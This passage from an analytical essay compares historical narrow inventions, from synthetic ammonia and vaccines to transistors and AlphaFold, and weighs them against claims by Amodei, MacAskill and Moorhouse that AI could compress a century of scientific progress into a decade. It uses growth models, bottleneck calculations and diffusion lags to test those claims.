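AlphaFold and GNoME differ in what their scores measure. Proteins already exist in living things, so biologists can learn from a correct shape about a molecule that does a job in a cell. A crystal that GNoME proposes may never have existed, and a calculation that it would be stable does not show that anyone can make it or would have a use for it. GNoME had a clear question and a great deal of data, mostly from calculations, but its score left out much of what chemists wanted to know. Counting its predictions therefore exaggerates its contribution even more than counting protein structures exaggerates AlphaFold's.

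### Answers to the five questions

1. *What was narrow?* AlphaFold is a narrow product, and it takes over a narrow part of other people's searches. Its inventors were not narrow, since they had to combine machine learning with biology and choose a problem that suited their methods. AlphaFold is good evidence that a narrow AI system can make predictions that defeated researchers for decades. But it did not invent itself, and it cannot decide which prediction matters.

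2. *Who chose the problem and judged the results?* Biologists set the problem, and the CASP assessors judged the predictions against experiments. Pauli's team decided what to do with the structure of Tmem81. Google decides how much to invest in such work, and its interests may differ from those of biologists who use the predictions free of charge. Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed* (2026) reports tensions within the company over AlphaFold's commercial returns.

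3. *How long were the lags?* The invention lag was about half a century from when biologists took up the problem, or 26 years from the first CASP contest. Diffusion among researchers was very fast, because the predictions were free and anyone could download them. Diffusion into medicine had barely begun five years later.

4. *Which complements did it need?* AlphaFold needed the Protein Data Bank, cheap DNA sequencing and powerful computers, all of which existed by 2020. For its predictions to improve health, researchers also need to learn what the proteins do and test drugs on patients. Those complements are still missing for most of the proteins whose shapes AlphaFold was the first to reveal.

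5. *What would have happened without it?* Another group would probably have solved the problem later, because the training data and the contest were open to everyone. The delay might have been several years, since AlphaFold 2 finished far ahead of its rivals in 2020. In the meantime biologists would have gone on solving structures by experiment at about the same rate, but would have studied fewer unfamiliar proteins. Medicine would look much the same in 2026, though perhaps not in 2036.

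## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table compares the six cases, with the two vaccines in separate rows. Studies of railways, steam engines and electric motors start from machines that already worked, so their row lists no invention lag.

| Case | Narrow product | Who chose the problem | Invention lag | Diffusion lag | Main complements | Likely outcome without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
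| Synthetic ammonia | Fixed nitrogen | Chemists and BASF | About 12 years | About 30 years to displace most Chilean nitrate | Cheap hydrogen, strong reactors, crops that could use it | Dearer nitrogen for 10 to 20 years |
| Smallpox vaccine | Protection from one disease | Jenner | At least 28 years | More than 170 years to reach every country | Freeze-drying, better needles, surveillance | Somebody else within a few decades |
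| mRNA vaccines | Protection from COVID-19 | Researchers, then governments | At least 27 years | About a year, mostly in richer countries | Modified mRNA, fatty coating, factories | Other COVID-19 vaccines |
| Transistor | A switch and amplifier | Managers at Bell Labs | About 21 years | 5 years to hearing aids, decades to the whole economy | Pure crystals, printed circuits, programs | A delay of a few years |
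| Short wheat and rice | Plants that stay upright | Foundations and governments | 10 to 15 years for wheat | About 5 years in the best-watered areas, decades in Africa | Fertilizer, water, credit, local breeding | Later and smaller gains |
| Railways, steam, motors | Transport on tracks, turning shafts | Railway companies and factory owners | – | About 100 years for steam, 40 for motors | High-pressure engines, rebuilt factories | Without railways, the US 3% to 8% poorer in 1890 |
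| AlphaFold | Predicted protein shapes | Biologists | About 50 years | Very short in research, barely begun in medicine | Protein archive, DNA sequencing, computers | A delay of perhaps several years |

The invention lags all fall between 10 and 28 years, except AlphaFold's. This may be partly a coincidence, because each lag depends on when one starts counting. The transistor, for example, took 21 years from Lilienfeld's patent filing but less than three from the founding of Kelly's group.

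The cases differ far more in how long the technologies took to spread, largely because the other things each one needed arrived at different times. Punjab had canals before the Mexican seed came, and biologists had computers before DeepMind published its predictions, but freeze-drying came long after the smallpox vaccine. How easily each technology could be copied also mattered. Seed reproduces and anyone can download DeepMind's predictions, while owners had to rebuild their factories one at a time to get the full benefit of electric motors.

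### Products, search methods and inventors

The products were mostly narrow. The transistor became a general-purpose technology, and steam engines and electric motors arguably did too, but each performs one function.

The search methods varied widely. BASF tested thousands of catalysts, and rice breeders made thousands of crosses. Jenner tested a belief that dairy workers already held. The Bell Labs group worked from theory and revised it when experiments gave unexpected results.

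A simple model shows what faster testing can and cannot do. Evenson and Kislev (2005) treat the breeding of Green Revolution varieties as a search, in which breeders try many candidates and keep the best. Suppose each cross raises yield by a random amount that averages 1%, with large gains rarer than small ones. If the gains follow what statisticians call an exponential distribution, then

expected gain from the best of n crosses = 1% × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/n)

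The best of ten crosses gives a gain of about 2.9%, the best of a hundred 5.2% and the best of a thousand 7.5%. Each tenfold increase in testing adds only about 2.3 percentage points. But if somebody finds better parent plants, so that the average gain is 3%, the best of ten crosses gives 8.8%, which is more than the best of a thousand from the original parents.

Borlaug's use of Norin 10 was a change of this kind, since it added a trait his tall wheats lacked. A narrow AI system could have helped him choose among the offspring, but someone first had to see that a short Japanese wheat might solve a problem in Mexico. Faster testing matters more when only one candidate works and the rest are useless, because testing ten times as fast finds it in about a tenth of the time.

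In every case the inventors were humans, who are general problem-solvers. This doesn't show on its own that the work required a general problem-solver, because until recently there was no other kind of inventor.

The inventors' own work is better evidence. Bosch used a method he had learned as a metallurgist to work out why the ammonia reactors burst. Bardeen and Brattain were studying one effect when they found another and recognized that it was useful. Developers could perhaps build a narrow AI system for either task now, but nobody knew beforehand that these tasks would be the important ones.

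The record therefore supports the claim that specific technologies deliver the benefits, but it also gives some reason to think that general problem-solvers were needed.

### People as the general problem-solvers

Supporters of narrow AI can accept all of this and reply that people already supply general intelligence, so a narrow AI system only has to be a better instrument for them to use. Every invention in the table came from people using instruments. If chemists with steel tubes and a test reactor could find a way to make ammonia cheaply, chemists with much better tools should be able to do more.

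Anthony Aguirre makes this point in *Keep the Future Human* when he says that better nuclear physics doesn't require an AI nuclear physicist because the world already has nuclear physicists. He sees no need for "a server farm full of a million digital geniuses" when there are millions of people whose talents AI could help to bring out. The reply is strong because it uses the main objection as a premise. AlphaFold also gives it some support, since Pauli's team used a prediction to choose an experiment it might not otherwise have thought of.

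*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) explains how such a division of labour could work on a large scale. It describes AI as a collection of services that each perform a task, such as translating a text or designing a spacecraft. Some services coordinate others. People request the services they need, and no single machine has to pursue a broad goal of its own.

Drexler's example is medical research, which includes jobs as different as developing techniques, modelling biological systems, running experiments and deciding which proposals to fund. He expects separate AI systems to take over these jobs one by one. He thinks progress could be "incremental, yet swift", because AI can also automate much of the work of developing new AI systems. People would still oversee spending, experiments on living things and the treatment of patients, and they would not have to tell one very powerful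 machine to cure cancer and hope that it used acceptable methods.

However, Drexler's model supports narrow AI less than it first appears to. His complete set of services includes developing new services, and he writes that such a set "in itself constitutes general artificial intelligence". He objects to putting every ability into one self-directed agent, but not to the whole collection having them all. Aguirre likewise allows composite systems in which no single component comes close to AGI but the whole is highly general and capable, provided that people can monitor and understand how the components work together. Both proposals are mainly about how to organize and control general abilities, and they don't show that a few hundred separate programs like AlphaFold would be enough.

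Drexler wrote that automated search relies on people to define what the program should search through, and expected this to continue "for some time to come". Mittasch's search for a catalyst worked in the same way, with people choosing the kind of mixture and then running repetitive tests. But Drexler gave no date, and AI has improved a great deal since 2019. If AI systems become good at choosing where to search, research will no longer depend on people to make that choice, though they may still want to.

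The reply also leaves open how fast the work can go. People can do the general part, but there are only so many researchers, and better instruments may not help them with every part of it.

### The failures missing from the list

Every technology in the table worked, because the list came from asking which inventions had changed the world. Plenty of well-funded programmes have also aimed at one specific result and fallen short:

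- WHO's expensive campaign against malaria did not eradicate the disease.
- Researchers still have no effective vaccine against HIV.
- Governments have paid for research on fusion power since the 1950s, but no power station runs on it yet.

Step 3 of the argument says only that a narrow technology can transform human life, and one real example is enough to prove that, so these failures don't affect it. They do matter when somebody uses the list to predict how well narrow AI will do. Suppose that 100 programmes each try to develop a narrow technology and ten succeed. A history of the ten would make the approach look excellent, but anyone deciding whether to pay for another programme needs to know about the other 90.

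Leaving out failures also makes invention look faster than it is. The six invention lags in the table have a median of about 24 years. Adding the HIV vaccine and fusion power, unfinished after more than 40 and 70 years respectively, raises the median only to about 28. But nobody knows how many unfinished programmes belong on the list. If there were six and each had already run for more than 50 years, the median would be above 50.

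A list of successes can also suggest the wrong reason for success. A good vaccine alone does not explain the end of smallpox, because yellow fever also had one and still exists. Narrowness does not explain AlphaFold's success either, because GNoME was just as narrow and proved far less useful. Whether a narrow approach works seems to depend heavily on the problem, and a list of solved problems contains mostly problems that suit one.

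The missing failures also weaken the opposing argument. People are general problem-solvers, and they ran the malaria campaign and have spent decades working on HIV and fusion. Their generality did not guarantee success, so the record gives no reason to assume that a general AI system would solve every problem people care about.

### How the cases depend on one another

The six cases are connected. Short wheat needed synthetic nitrogen, and many farmers in Punjab irrigate it with electric pumps. AlphaFold ran on chips containing billions of transistors, which need electricity. The designers of the COVID-19 vaccines and of AlphaFold drew on decades of experiments on protein shapes. The smallpox campaign led to WHO's childhood vaccination programme.

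Fertilizer and short wheat, like a railway's engines and rails, can't sensibly be given separate shares of the credit that add up to the whole. By Borlaug's figures, 40 kilograms of nitrogen add at least 800 kilograms of grain to a field of short wheat. Without the nitrogen, the farmer would lose all 800 kilograms. With the nitrogen but the old wheat, the farmer would lose 400. The two losses add up to 1,200 kilograms, which is 50% more than the whole gain.

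The cases also provide fewer than six independent tests of the argument. For example, if synthetic nitrogen mattered less than most estimates imply, some of the gains credited to it may have come from better seed, and the verdicts on both cases would change.

The links between inventions matter for narrow AI because somebody has to notice them. BASF's chemists had no reason to think about the height of wheat. Forty years later, Borlaug could see that factories were able to supply plenty of nitrogen and that tall wheat fell over when farmers applied it. Neither a program that found better ammonia catalysts nor one that picked the best tall wheats would have revealed this problem. A collection of narrow AI systems would need people, or some more general system, to see which part was missing.

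### Knowing why and knowing how

The economic historian Joel Mokyr, who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, argues that neither specific inventions nor clever people are enough on their own to explain lasting economic growth.

The Nobel Prize's *From stagnation to sustained growth* (2025) explains that Mokyr divides useful knowledge into propositional knowledge, which is knowing why something works, and prescriptive knowledge, which is knowing how to make it work, for instance from a recipe or a drawing. Before the Industrial Revolution, inventors mostly knew how to make things work without knowing why they worked. This made it hard to build on what they had, and they wasted effort on hopeless projects such as perpetual motion machines.

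During the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, scientists began to insist on precise measurements and repeatable experiments. Theory and practice then started to improve each other. For example, engineers used new discoveries about air pressure and vacuums to make better steam engines. According to Mokyr, lasting growth also required skilled artisans who could turn designs into working products, and a society that did not let established interests block change.

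Between 1300 and 1700, people in England and Sweden had windmills, heavy ploughs and eventually printing presses, but average income hardly grew. Useful inventions were therefore not enough to start lasting growth, and neither were general problem-solvers, since both countries had always had plenty of them. In the past 200 years, by contrast, income per person has grown by around 1.5% a year, which doubles it in about 47 years.

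Some important inventions came from people who knew how to make them work without understanding why they worked. James Hargreaves, for example, developed the spinning jenny, a machine that spun several threads at once, by tinkering rather than by applying scientific principles, according to Econlib. Jenner and Mittasch could not fully explain their successes either. At Bell Labs, by contrast, theory and practice improved each other, much as Mokyr describes.

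Not knowing why something works can also make it harder to persuade people to use it. In the nineteenth century, the physician Ignaz Semmelweis found that fewer mothers died when doctors washed their hands. The Nobel Prize account suggests that his ideas might have had an earlier impact if he could have shown that washing killed dangerous bacteria. This is plausible, but many doctors adopted Jenner's vaccine even though he could not explain why it worked, so the missing explanation was probably not the only obstacle.

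According to the same account, AI could strengthen the link between theory and practice. AlphaFold already does this in one direction. Its predictions help biologists work out why a protein behaves as it does, even though the program contains no explicit theory of folding. It is less clear that a narrow AI system could do what the Bell Labs group did, because the group had to change the question it was asking.

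### A method of inventing

Hybrid corn was something between a single invention and a general problem-solver. A hybrid is a cross between genetically different plants, and it can be more vigorous than either parent. In 1918 the breeder D. F. Jones developed the double cross, which combines four parent lines and became the basis of commercial hybrid corn. Breeders had to apply this method separately in each locality, and *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (Griliches, 1960) shows how long that took.

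Good hybrids reached farmers in the Corn Belt of the Midwest in the early 1930s, more than ten years after the double cross, and began to appear in the South only in the mid-1940s. Once a suitable hybrid was available, its use followed an S-shaped curve, slow at first, then fast, then slow again:

share of corn land = ceiling ÷ (1 + e^(−speed × (year − midpoint year)))

The share rises from 12% to 88% of its ceiling in four years at a speed of 1 and in eight years at a speed of 0.5.

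Griliches found that farmers switched faster where they stood to gain more. Hybrids yielded about 15% to 20% more than ordinary corn almost everywhere, or 7.5 to 10 extra bushels on an acre that had produced 50, but only 3 or 4 on an acre that had produced 20. Low profits also limited how much land was eventually switched to hybrids. In the dry western parts of Nebraska, Kansas and South Dakota, they spread to only 30% to 60% of the corn land. A faster breeding method would have let adoption start earlier in each area, but it would have done less to make farmers switch quickly or to make poor land profitable.

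Cockburn, Henderson and Stern (2019), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Innovation*, apply Griliches's idea to AI. They note that many research tools only make existing research cheaper or better, while some change how a whole field works. For example, a mouse genetically engineered for research changed medicine but is no use in aircraft design. A few tools change many fields at once. Lenses did so after people built microscopes and telescopes, and Cockburn and colleagues think that deep learning, which trains large neural networks on data, may do so too.

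On this view, AlphaFold is like the mouse and deep learning is like the lens. This makes von Wendt's future of many specialized AI systems more plausible, because engineers could apply the same broad method to one problem after another, as breeders did with corn, instead of inventing each system from nothing. But each new problem would need its own data and its own test, as each locality needed its own hybrid.

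The evidence that deep learning has this effect was still thin in 2019. Cockburn and colleagues studied papers and patents from 1990 to 2015 and found that publications on machine learning turned sharply towards applications after 2009. This shows that researchers were trying the method on many problems, but not that it made them better at inventing things.

Griliches also found that seed companies usually went first to the areas where they expected the largest profits. Jones had done his work in Connecticut, but companies began selling hybrids in the heart of the Corn Belt. Companies that build narrow AI systems have the same reason to start with the most profitable problems, which may not be the ones that matter most to human welfare. With corn, public research partly made up for the companies' focus on profit. State research stations in Minnesota and Wisconsin began work on hybrids very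 early and contributed far more than the importance of corn in those states would suggest.

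## How the claims of a century of progress in a decade are built

Corn breeders had a method of inventing, but they had to apply it themselves in each locality. The compression claim, the forecast that AI will bring decades of progress in about ten years, assumes that AI will do that work too, as an inventor in its own right. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei bases his argument for the claim on how discoveries happen in biology. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, published in March 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse base theirs on the growth of research effort, the total thinking work that people and machines devote to research.

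### What Amodei means by powerful AI

Amodei dislikes the term AGI and writes about powerful AI instead. He defines it by six properties:

- It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, such as biology, programming and writing.
- It can do whatever a person working at a computer can do, including ordering materials and directing experiments.
- It works by itself on tasks that take hours, days or weeks, and asks for clarification when it needs to.
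- It has no body, but it can control robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.
- Its owners can run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.
- The copies can work on separate tasks or together.

He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". A million copies at ten times human speed would do as much thinking as ten million people, about the number of researchers in the world today. His five to ten years begin only when such a system exists. He thinks that could happen as early as 2026 or take much longer, and he assumes it for the rest of the essay.

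### What more intelligence cannot speed up

Amodei rejects both the idea that powerful AI would transform the world within days and the idea that better thinking would add very little. He argues that extra intelligence is of little use when something else is scarce, just as an air force with too few planes gains little from more pilots. He lists five things that could be scarce.

| Limiting factor | Example | What more intelligence could do |
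|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to follow one another | Find laboratory methods that replace some animal experiments |
| Need for data | Physicists have more theories than their particle accelerators can test | Help to build a bigger accelerator sooner |
| Intrinsic complexity | The motion of three bodies under gravity is chaotic | Predict only slightly further ahead |
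| Constraints from humans | Clinical trials must follow the law, and people are slow to change their habits | Help to improve the trial system |
| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light | Nothing |

Amodei expects these factors to hold intelligence back severely at first and less later, as it finds ways round them. In a footnote, he adds that AI will probably help to build better AI, but that this will matter less than people imagine because the other factors will still apply. A commenter on the forum LessWrong objected that Amodei gives no reason for AI to stop just above the level of the best humans. The objection is fair, because if intelligence can find ways round most of the limits, more intelligence would presumably find them faster.

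### From one major discovery a year to ten

The argument about biology runs as follows.

1. Biologists make about one major discovery a year, and these discoveries drive more than half of all progress in the field.
2. Very few people make them, and often the same people make several, which suggests skill rather than luck.
3. They often come years later than they could have.
4. Many of them do not depend on one another, so researchers could work on them at the same time.
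5. Many more talented researchers could therefore make such discoveries at least ten times as often, and powerful AI would supply the talent.
6. Most other progress in biology follows from these discoveries, so powerful AI could bring 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10.

Most of the discoveries Amodei has in mind are tools for measuring living things or changing them precisely, such as new kinds of microscope, genome sequencing and mRNA vaccines. His main example of a discovery that could have come earlier is CRISPR, a gene-editing technique adapted from the immune system of bacteria. Biologists had known of the bacterial system since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes in general.

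Step 5 requires an AI that does everything a biologist does. Amodei says this is the point on which people most often misunderstand him. Many biologists think of AI as a way to analyse data, and object that it cannot fix bad data. He replies that he means a virtual biologist, which would design experiments, invent new measurement methods, and run the work by controlling laboratory robots or telling people what to do, much as a professor directs graduate students. Amodei cites AlphaFold as a proof of principle, but calls it "a narrow tool in a narrow domain".

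The range in step 6 is less cautious than it looks, because 50 years of progress in 5 and 100 years in 10 are both ten times the normal speed. That speed also depends on the rest of progress following from the major discoveries. If major discoveries account for half of progress and come ten times as often, while the other half continues at its old pace, biology would move 5.5 times as fast. It would make 55 years of progress in ten years, or about 27 in five.

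Steps 2 and 3 are plausible but not conclusive. A biologist who has made one great discovery can more easily get money, equipment and good students, so a second success may be partly due to these advantages as well as to skill. The fact that an advance came late doesn't show that cleverer people could have made it sooner unless they already had the evidence and tools they needed. For example, someone could have worked out the theory of the junction transistor a decade earlier, but nobody could have built one without better crystals.

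Step 4 explains why Amodei expects a tenfold increase and doubts a hundredfold one. Suppose each discovery takes two years of experiments, and discoveries come in chains of four that must happen in order. One chain takes eight years, however clever the researchers are. But 25 chains run in parallel would produce 100 discoveries in the same eight years, about a century's worth at the present rate. Adding more chains would not produce the second discovery in any of them within the first two years. He is therefore open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical of 100 years in one.

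He presents the tenfold figure as a guess. His estimate of one major discovery a year comes from his own experience as a biologist, and another biologist might list more or fewer discoveries.

### Clinical trials and the essays of 2026

New treatments also have to pass clinical trials. Amodei argues that trials take so long partly because most drugs barely work. To detect an effect half as large, a trial needs roughly four times as many patients. He expects AI to find drugs with large effects, which could go from start to finish in about a year. His example is the COVID-19 vaccines. Regulators authorized them after about nine months of trials, and he thinks they should arguably have approved them in two. Two months seems too short, since the wait for the second dose and the monitoring after it took about three. As he acknowledges, a drug meant to slow ageing would take far longer to show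 any effect, unless researchers found a faster way to test it.

Amodei's more recent *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) puts more weight on this obstacle. He writes that a drug typically takes seven or eight years to pass through the American or European regulatory system, and warns that without reforms AI will "jam or overload this system". If approval takes one year, drugs designed in the first nine years of a decade can all reach patients by the end of it, but if approval takes eight years, only those designed in the first two can.

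Amodei's dates have hardly changed. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he repeats his definition of powerful AI and says that it could be one or two years away. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he writes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, which means between 2031 and 2036. His 2024 essay gave 7 to 12 years on an aggressive timeline, which comes to the same dates.

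In the September essay, Amodei also calls for companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei warns against racing ahead on AI models* quotes him as saying that even "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the danger. A slowdown of that length would presumably delay the cures by about as long.

### The growth model

MacAskill and Moorhouse make a more general argument that does not depend on how biology works. They use an idea production function, a formula with which economists relate technological progress to research effort. Its standard form is

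growth rate of technology = c × (research effort)^λ ÷ (technology level)^β

where c is a constant, and λ (lambda) and β (beta) describe two kinds of diminishing returns.

Duplicated work makes λ, the exponent on the number of researchers, less than 1. Economists call this the "stepping on toes" effect, and Bloom and colleagues also allowed for it in their study of chips. If λ is 0.75, twice as many researchers produce about 1.7 times as much progress.

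Researchers also tend to find the easiest ideas first, so later progress takes more work. This "fishing-out" effect makes β greater than 0. If β is 3, doubling the technology level cuts the growth rate to an eighth unless research effort rises. Moore's law, for example, has required a growing number of researchers for each doubling.

MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that research effort would have to rise at least 600-fold over ten years to produce a century of progress in that time. It would have to nearly double every year.

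Going ten times as fast takes 600 times the effort because fishing out makes the last ideas of the century much harder to find than the first. If λ is set to 1 for simplicity, the technology level depends only on the total amount of research done so far. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year, so the next hundred years would contain about 1,260 times as much research as this year. To fit that into ten years, research effort would have to grow steadily to about 850 times its starting level. If human research grew by 3.6% a year instead, the answer would be about 600.

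With the same 4% growth, the stepping-on-toes effect raises the requirement to about 2,600-fold if λ is 0.75 and about 25,000-fold if λ is 0.5.

### Where so much research would come from

Human researchers could not increase their effort nearly this much in ten years, but MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI could. On the trends of early 2025, more efficient software let companies run about ten times as many copies of a model on the same chips each year. The computing power they used to run models was also growing by a factor of about 2.5 each year. Together, these trends multiply the number of AI workers by about 25 a year.

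That is growth of 2,400% a year, or 600 times the human rate of 4%. This ratio of growth rates matches the 600-fold rise in effort only by coincidence.

As long as AI does only a small part of research, rapid growth in its contribution barely raises the total research effort. The argument therefore starts from parity, when AI contributes as much research effort as all human researchers. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect parity within two decades and think it could come well within one. They then describe two scenarios for the decade after parity.

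| Increase over ten years | Conservative scenario | Aggressive scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power for training AI | None | 1,000-fold |
| Efficiency of the algorithms | 10,000-fold | 10 million-fold |
| Computing power for running AI | 1,000-fold | 10,000-fold |
| AI research effort (the three multiplied) | 10 million-fold | 100 trillion-fold |

In the aggressive scenario, AI speeds up the improvement of AI software, and the better software speeds up further improvement. The paper puts the odds of this feedback loop at roughly even. The conservative scenario leaves out the loop and assumes that companies can no longer build larger training runs because they lack the electrical power. A later passage gives the conservative increase as ten billion-fold, but the assumed fivefold annual growth would produce about a ten million-fold increase over a decade.

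MacAskill and Moorhouse say that a ten million-fold rise would bring more than three hundred years of progress. The simplified calculation gives a similar answer. Ten years of fivefold annual growth would contain about six million times as much research as the starting year. People increasing their effort by 4% a year would need about 316 years to do that much.

The conservative scenario would supply 400 times even the 25,000-fold requirement, so the exact values of λ and β make little difference. The result depends far more on whether AI can do the same job as human researchers.

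### Experiments and the average rate of progress

MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that their formula assumes AI can substitute for human researchers and that progress depends on thinking alone. Real research also needs laboratory equipment, people to handle it, and time for experiments to run. To allow for this, they round the requirement up to 1,000-fold and then multiply it by ten, to 10,000-fold. The conservative scenario still supplies a thousand times that amount.

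The extra factor of ten was chosen as a cautious allowance and not derived from data. It also assumes that more thinking can make up for missing experiments, which is not always true. Suppose a project needs six years of thinking and then four years of waiting for experiments. Doing the thinking instantly would cut the project from ten years to four, and a further thousandfold increase in research effort would not shorten it any more.

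They answer that AI could shorten the waiting too. It could spend the equivalent of millions of years of human work on designing the most useful experiments, reuse old data, and replace some experiments with simulations. People could move from thinking to running experiments, and robots could later join them. This answer is good where simulations are accurate or many experiments can run side by side, but weaker for a drug that takes years to show whether it works.

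They also argue that overall progress is an average across fields, so the slowest fields do not determine it. Even if medicine and high-energy physics made no progress, they write, advances in mathematics, computer science and computational biology could make up for it. If two of ten equally important fields made no progress, the other eight would each have to make 125 years of progress for the average to reach a century.

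The reply works for MacAskill and Moorhouse's claim, but it weakens the link between that claim and the benefits people hope for. An average of a century of progress across fields would not cure cancer if medicine made none. Amodei cannot use the same reply, because his forecast is about biology. The reply also assumes that the fast fields do not depend on the slow ones.

Taking all this into account, MacAskill and Moorhouse still think that a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not.

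### The supply of inventors

In both arguments, AI increases the supply of inventors, and the resulting inventions could be as narrow as a vaccine. Amodei wants many more talented researchers. MacAskill and Moorhouse measure AI research effort by the number of human researchers, working remotely, who would contribute as much.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* illustrates a compressed century by listing advances made between 1925 and 2025 and imagining them all happening in ten years, with the first moon landing in 1929. The list is mostly specific technologies, such as penicillin, oral contraceptives, jet aircraft, transistor radios and high-yield crops. But MacAskill and Moorhouse use "technological progress" very broadly, so it also includes quantum theory, the theory of computation and the spread of universal human rights. Synthetic fertilizer is on the list too, although BASF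 was already making it in 1913, so they seem to count the spread of a technology as well as its invention. Compressing such a century would also mean shortening diffusion lags, which the formula has no term for.

Someone can therefore agree with von Wendt that specific technologies bring the benefits and still think that only general AI could bring a century's worth of them in ten years. Narrow AI systems could add to research effort too. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite AlphaFold as a specialized system that already speeds up research more than extra people would. How much such systems could increase total research effort depends on how much of the work they leave to people.

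Suppose every research project needs the same mix of tasks, and narrow AI systems do 90% of the work almost instantly. If people spend all their time on the remaining 10%, they can finish ten times as many projects. With the same number of people, a 600-fold increase would require the human share to fall to about 0.17%, and a 10,000-fold increase would require it to fall to 0.01%. A collection of narrow systems that left so little for people to do would be close to the complete set of services that Drexler counts as general AI.

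## What past inventions can and cannot show about compressing decades of progress

Karl von Wendt asks whether a specific technology can transform human life, while Dario Amodei asks how soon many such technologies could arrive. Both can point to the same inventions because their questions differ. The history of ammonia, vaccines and transistors is good evidence on the first question but much weaker evidence on the second.

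### One invention and three hundred

MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a century of progress that contains hundreds of inventions, and each needs inventors. The fact that one narrow product changed the world does not show that hundreds of inventions could arrive together.

Suppose a century of progress consists of 300 inventions, and each takes ten people ten years. Spread evenly over the century, this work would occupy about 30 teams, or 300 people, at a time. To finish in a decade, all 300 teams would have to start on the first day, which would require 3,000 people. The harder problem is that every team would finish at the same time, so none could use another's results. The wheat breeders would have no cheap nitrogen fertilizer, for example, and AlphaFold's makers would have no chips. Compressing a century of progress into a decade therefore requires each invention to take much less than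 ten years, as well as more inventors.

Von Wendt can reply that he promised an amazing future but didn't say it would arrive by 2036. Aguirre likewise accepts that cures will take longer without AGI. The gap between what narrow AI could make possible and how soon it would do so is a problem only for someone who expects it to meet the compression claim's timetable.

Slow growth in the past is not strong evidence against that timetable either. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve*, a 2023 essay, points out that the trend growth of income per person in the world's leading economy has never exceeded 3% a year, despite steam, electricity and computers. At 2% a year, income rises about sevenfold in a century. The same rise in ten years would take growth of about 22% a year. The essay sensibly treats the 3% as a baseline that only strong evidence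 should shift, but growth was close to zero for most of history, and somebody in 1700 could have used the same reasoning to rule out the industrial revolution. People also made all the inventions behind the 3%, so it cannot show what would happen if machines started inventing too.

### When AI does half the work

Narrow AI systems speed up some steps of research and leave the rest to people. Jones models research as a set of tasks and calculates how fast a laboratory with a fixed budget can make progress when machines do some of them.

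The result depends on how much a slow task holds up the others, which Jones measures with θ (unrelated to the θ in the formula for market access). With the strictest bottlenecks, research moves at the pace of its slowest task. At θ = −1, its pace depends on the harmonic mean of the tasks' speeds, an average that gives the most weight to small values.

Suppose people do every task at first, and then AI takes over some of them, with unlimited ability and at negligible cost. Jones's main equation then reduces to

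speed-up = (1 ÷ share of tasks left to people)^((θ − 1) ÷ θ)

If AI takes half the tasks, the laboratory can spend its whole budget on the other half, so people can do twice as much of that work. With the strictest bottlenecks, research goes only twice as fast. With looser bottlenecks (θ = −1), it goes four times as fast, because abundant AI work partly makes up for scarce human work.

A fourfold speedup would fit a century of research into 25 years, at least until the easiest ideas ran out. For a tenfold speedup, AI would have to leave people only 10% of the tasks if bottlenecks were as strict as possible, or 32% at θ = −1.

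Jones thinks −1 is a reasonable guess. He cites a study of hundreds of scientific and technical fields that found roughly that value for the typical field. The study compared teams of different people, so it is only indirect evidence about machines. As a check from his own work, he notes that economists rely on a calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand and takes his computer a minute, but their understanding of the economy has not grown nearly as fast as their computing speed. New tools can also create new tasks for people. The economist Bronwyn Hall, commenting on Jones's paper, gives the example of particle physics, where computers transformed key tasks but people still do a large share of the important ones.

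Starting from a rough estimate of today's division of labour, Jones calculates that at θ = −1, AI, however clever, would have to take over about half of what human researchers now do before a tenfold speed-up became possible. He expects this to be much easier in pure mathematics or software design than in drug development. A technician who fills test tubes on an AI's instructions is still doing a human task, and the bottleneck disappears only when robots fill the tubes. This weakens a reply Amodei could make, that his virtual biologist would not stop at half the tasks.

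Jones also sees a second bottleneck, between fields, which MacAskill and Moorhouse's average leaves out. If eight of ten equally important fields speed up tenfold and two stay at their old pace, the ordinary average is 8.2 times the old speed, but the harmonic mean is only about 3.6 times. The harmonic mean seems closer to what people would experience, though the ordinary average may be a fair measure of knowledge alone.

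### Faster invention and slow adoption

If inventing something takes four years and spreading it takes forty, inventing it ten times as fast saves 3.6 years out of 44, or about 8%. The saving is the same whether a narrow program or AGI does the inventing, so diffusion lags are as much a reason to doubt hopes for general AI as for narrow AI.

Princeton computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan have made the best-known case that AI will spread slowly. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (2026) describes many "speed limits" between a new AI capability and its economic effect. Companies have to build products, organizations have to change how they work, and everyone has to deal with regulation. In *AGI is not a milestone*, they add that if steam power had been enough to start an industrial revolution, the Roman Empire would have had one.

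A 2025 guide to their views, also published in AI as Normal Technology, distinguishes deployment from diffusion. A company can deploy a new model to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but diffusion takes longer because those people have to find out what the model is good for and change their habits. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users chose them on any given day. In American Medical Association surveys, 12% of doctors in 2024 said they asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before. Both figures are old by the standards of AI, and use may have grown faster since.

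Kapoor and Narayanan also argue that AI tends to speed up steps that were not bottlenecks. Earlier software has already sped up the easy parts of most jobs, and regulation or other outside constraints often slow the rest. Air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of not modernizing it are obvious. The Gradient gives a similar example from the London Underground, which still employs train drivers decades after engineers learned to automate at least part of their work.

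Much of this is convincing, but the 8% figure depends on the lags chosen. The table repeats the calculation with the lags from the historical cases. It uses 12 years for the invention of short wheat, and for the transistor it counts diffusion until American productivity rose after 1995.

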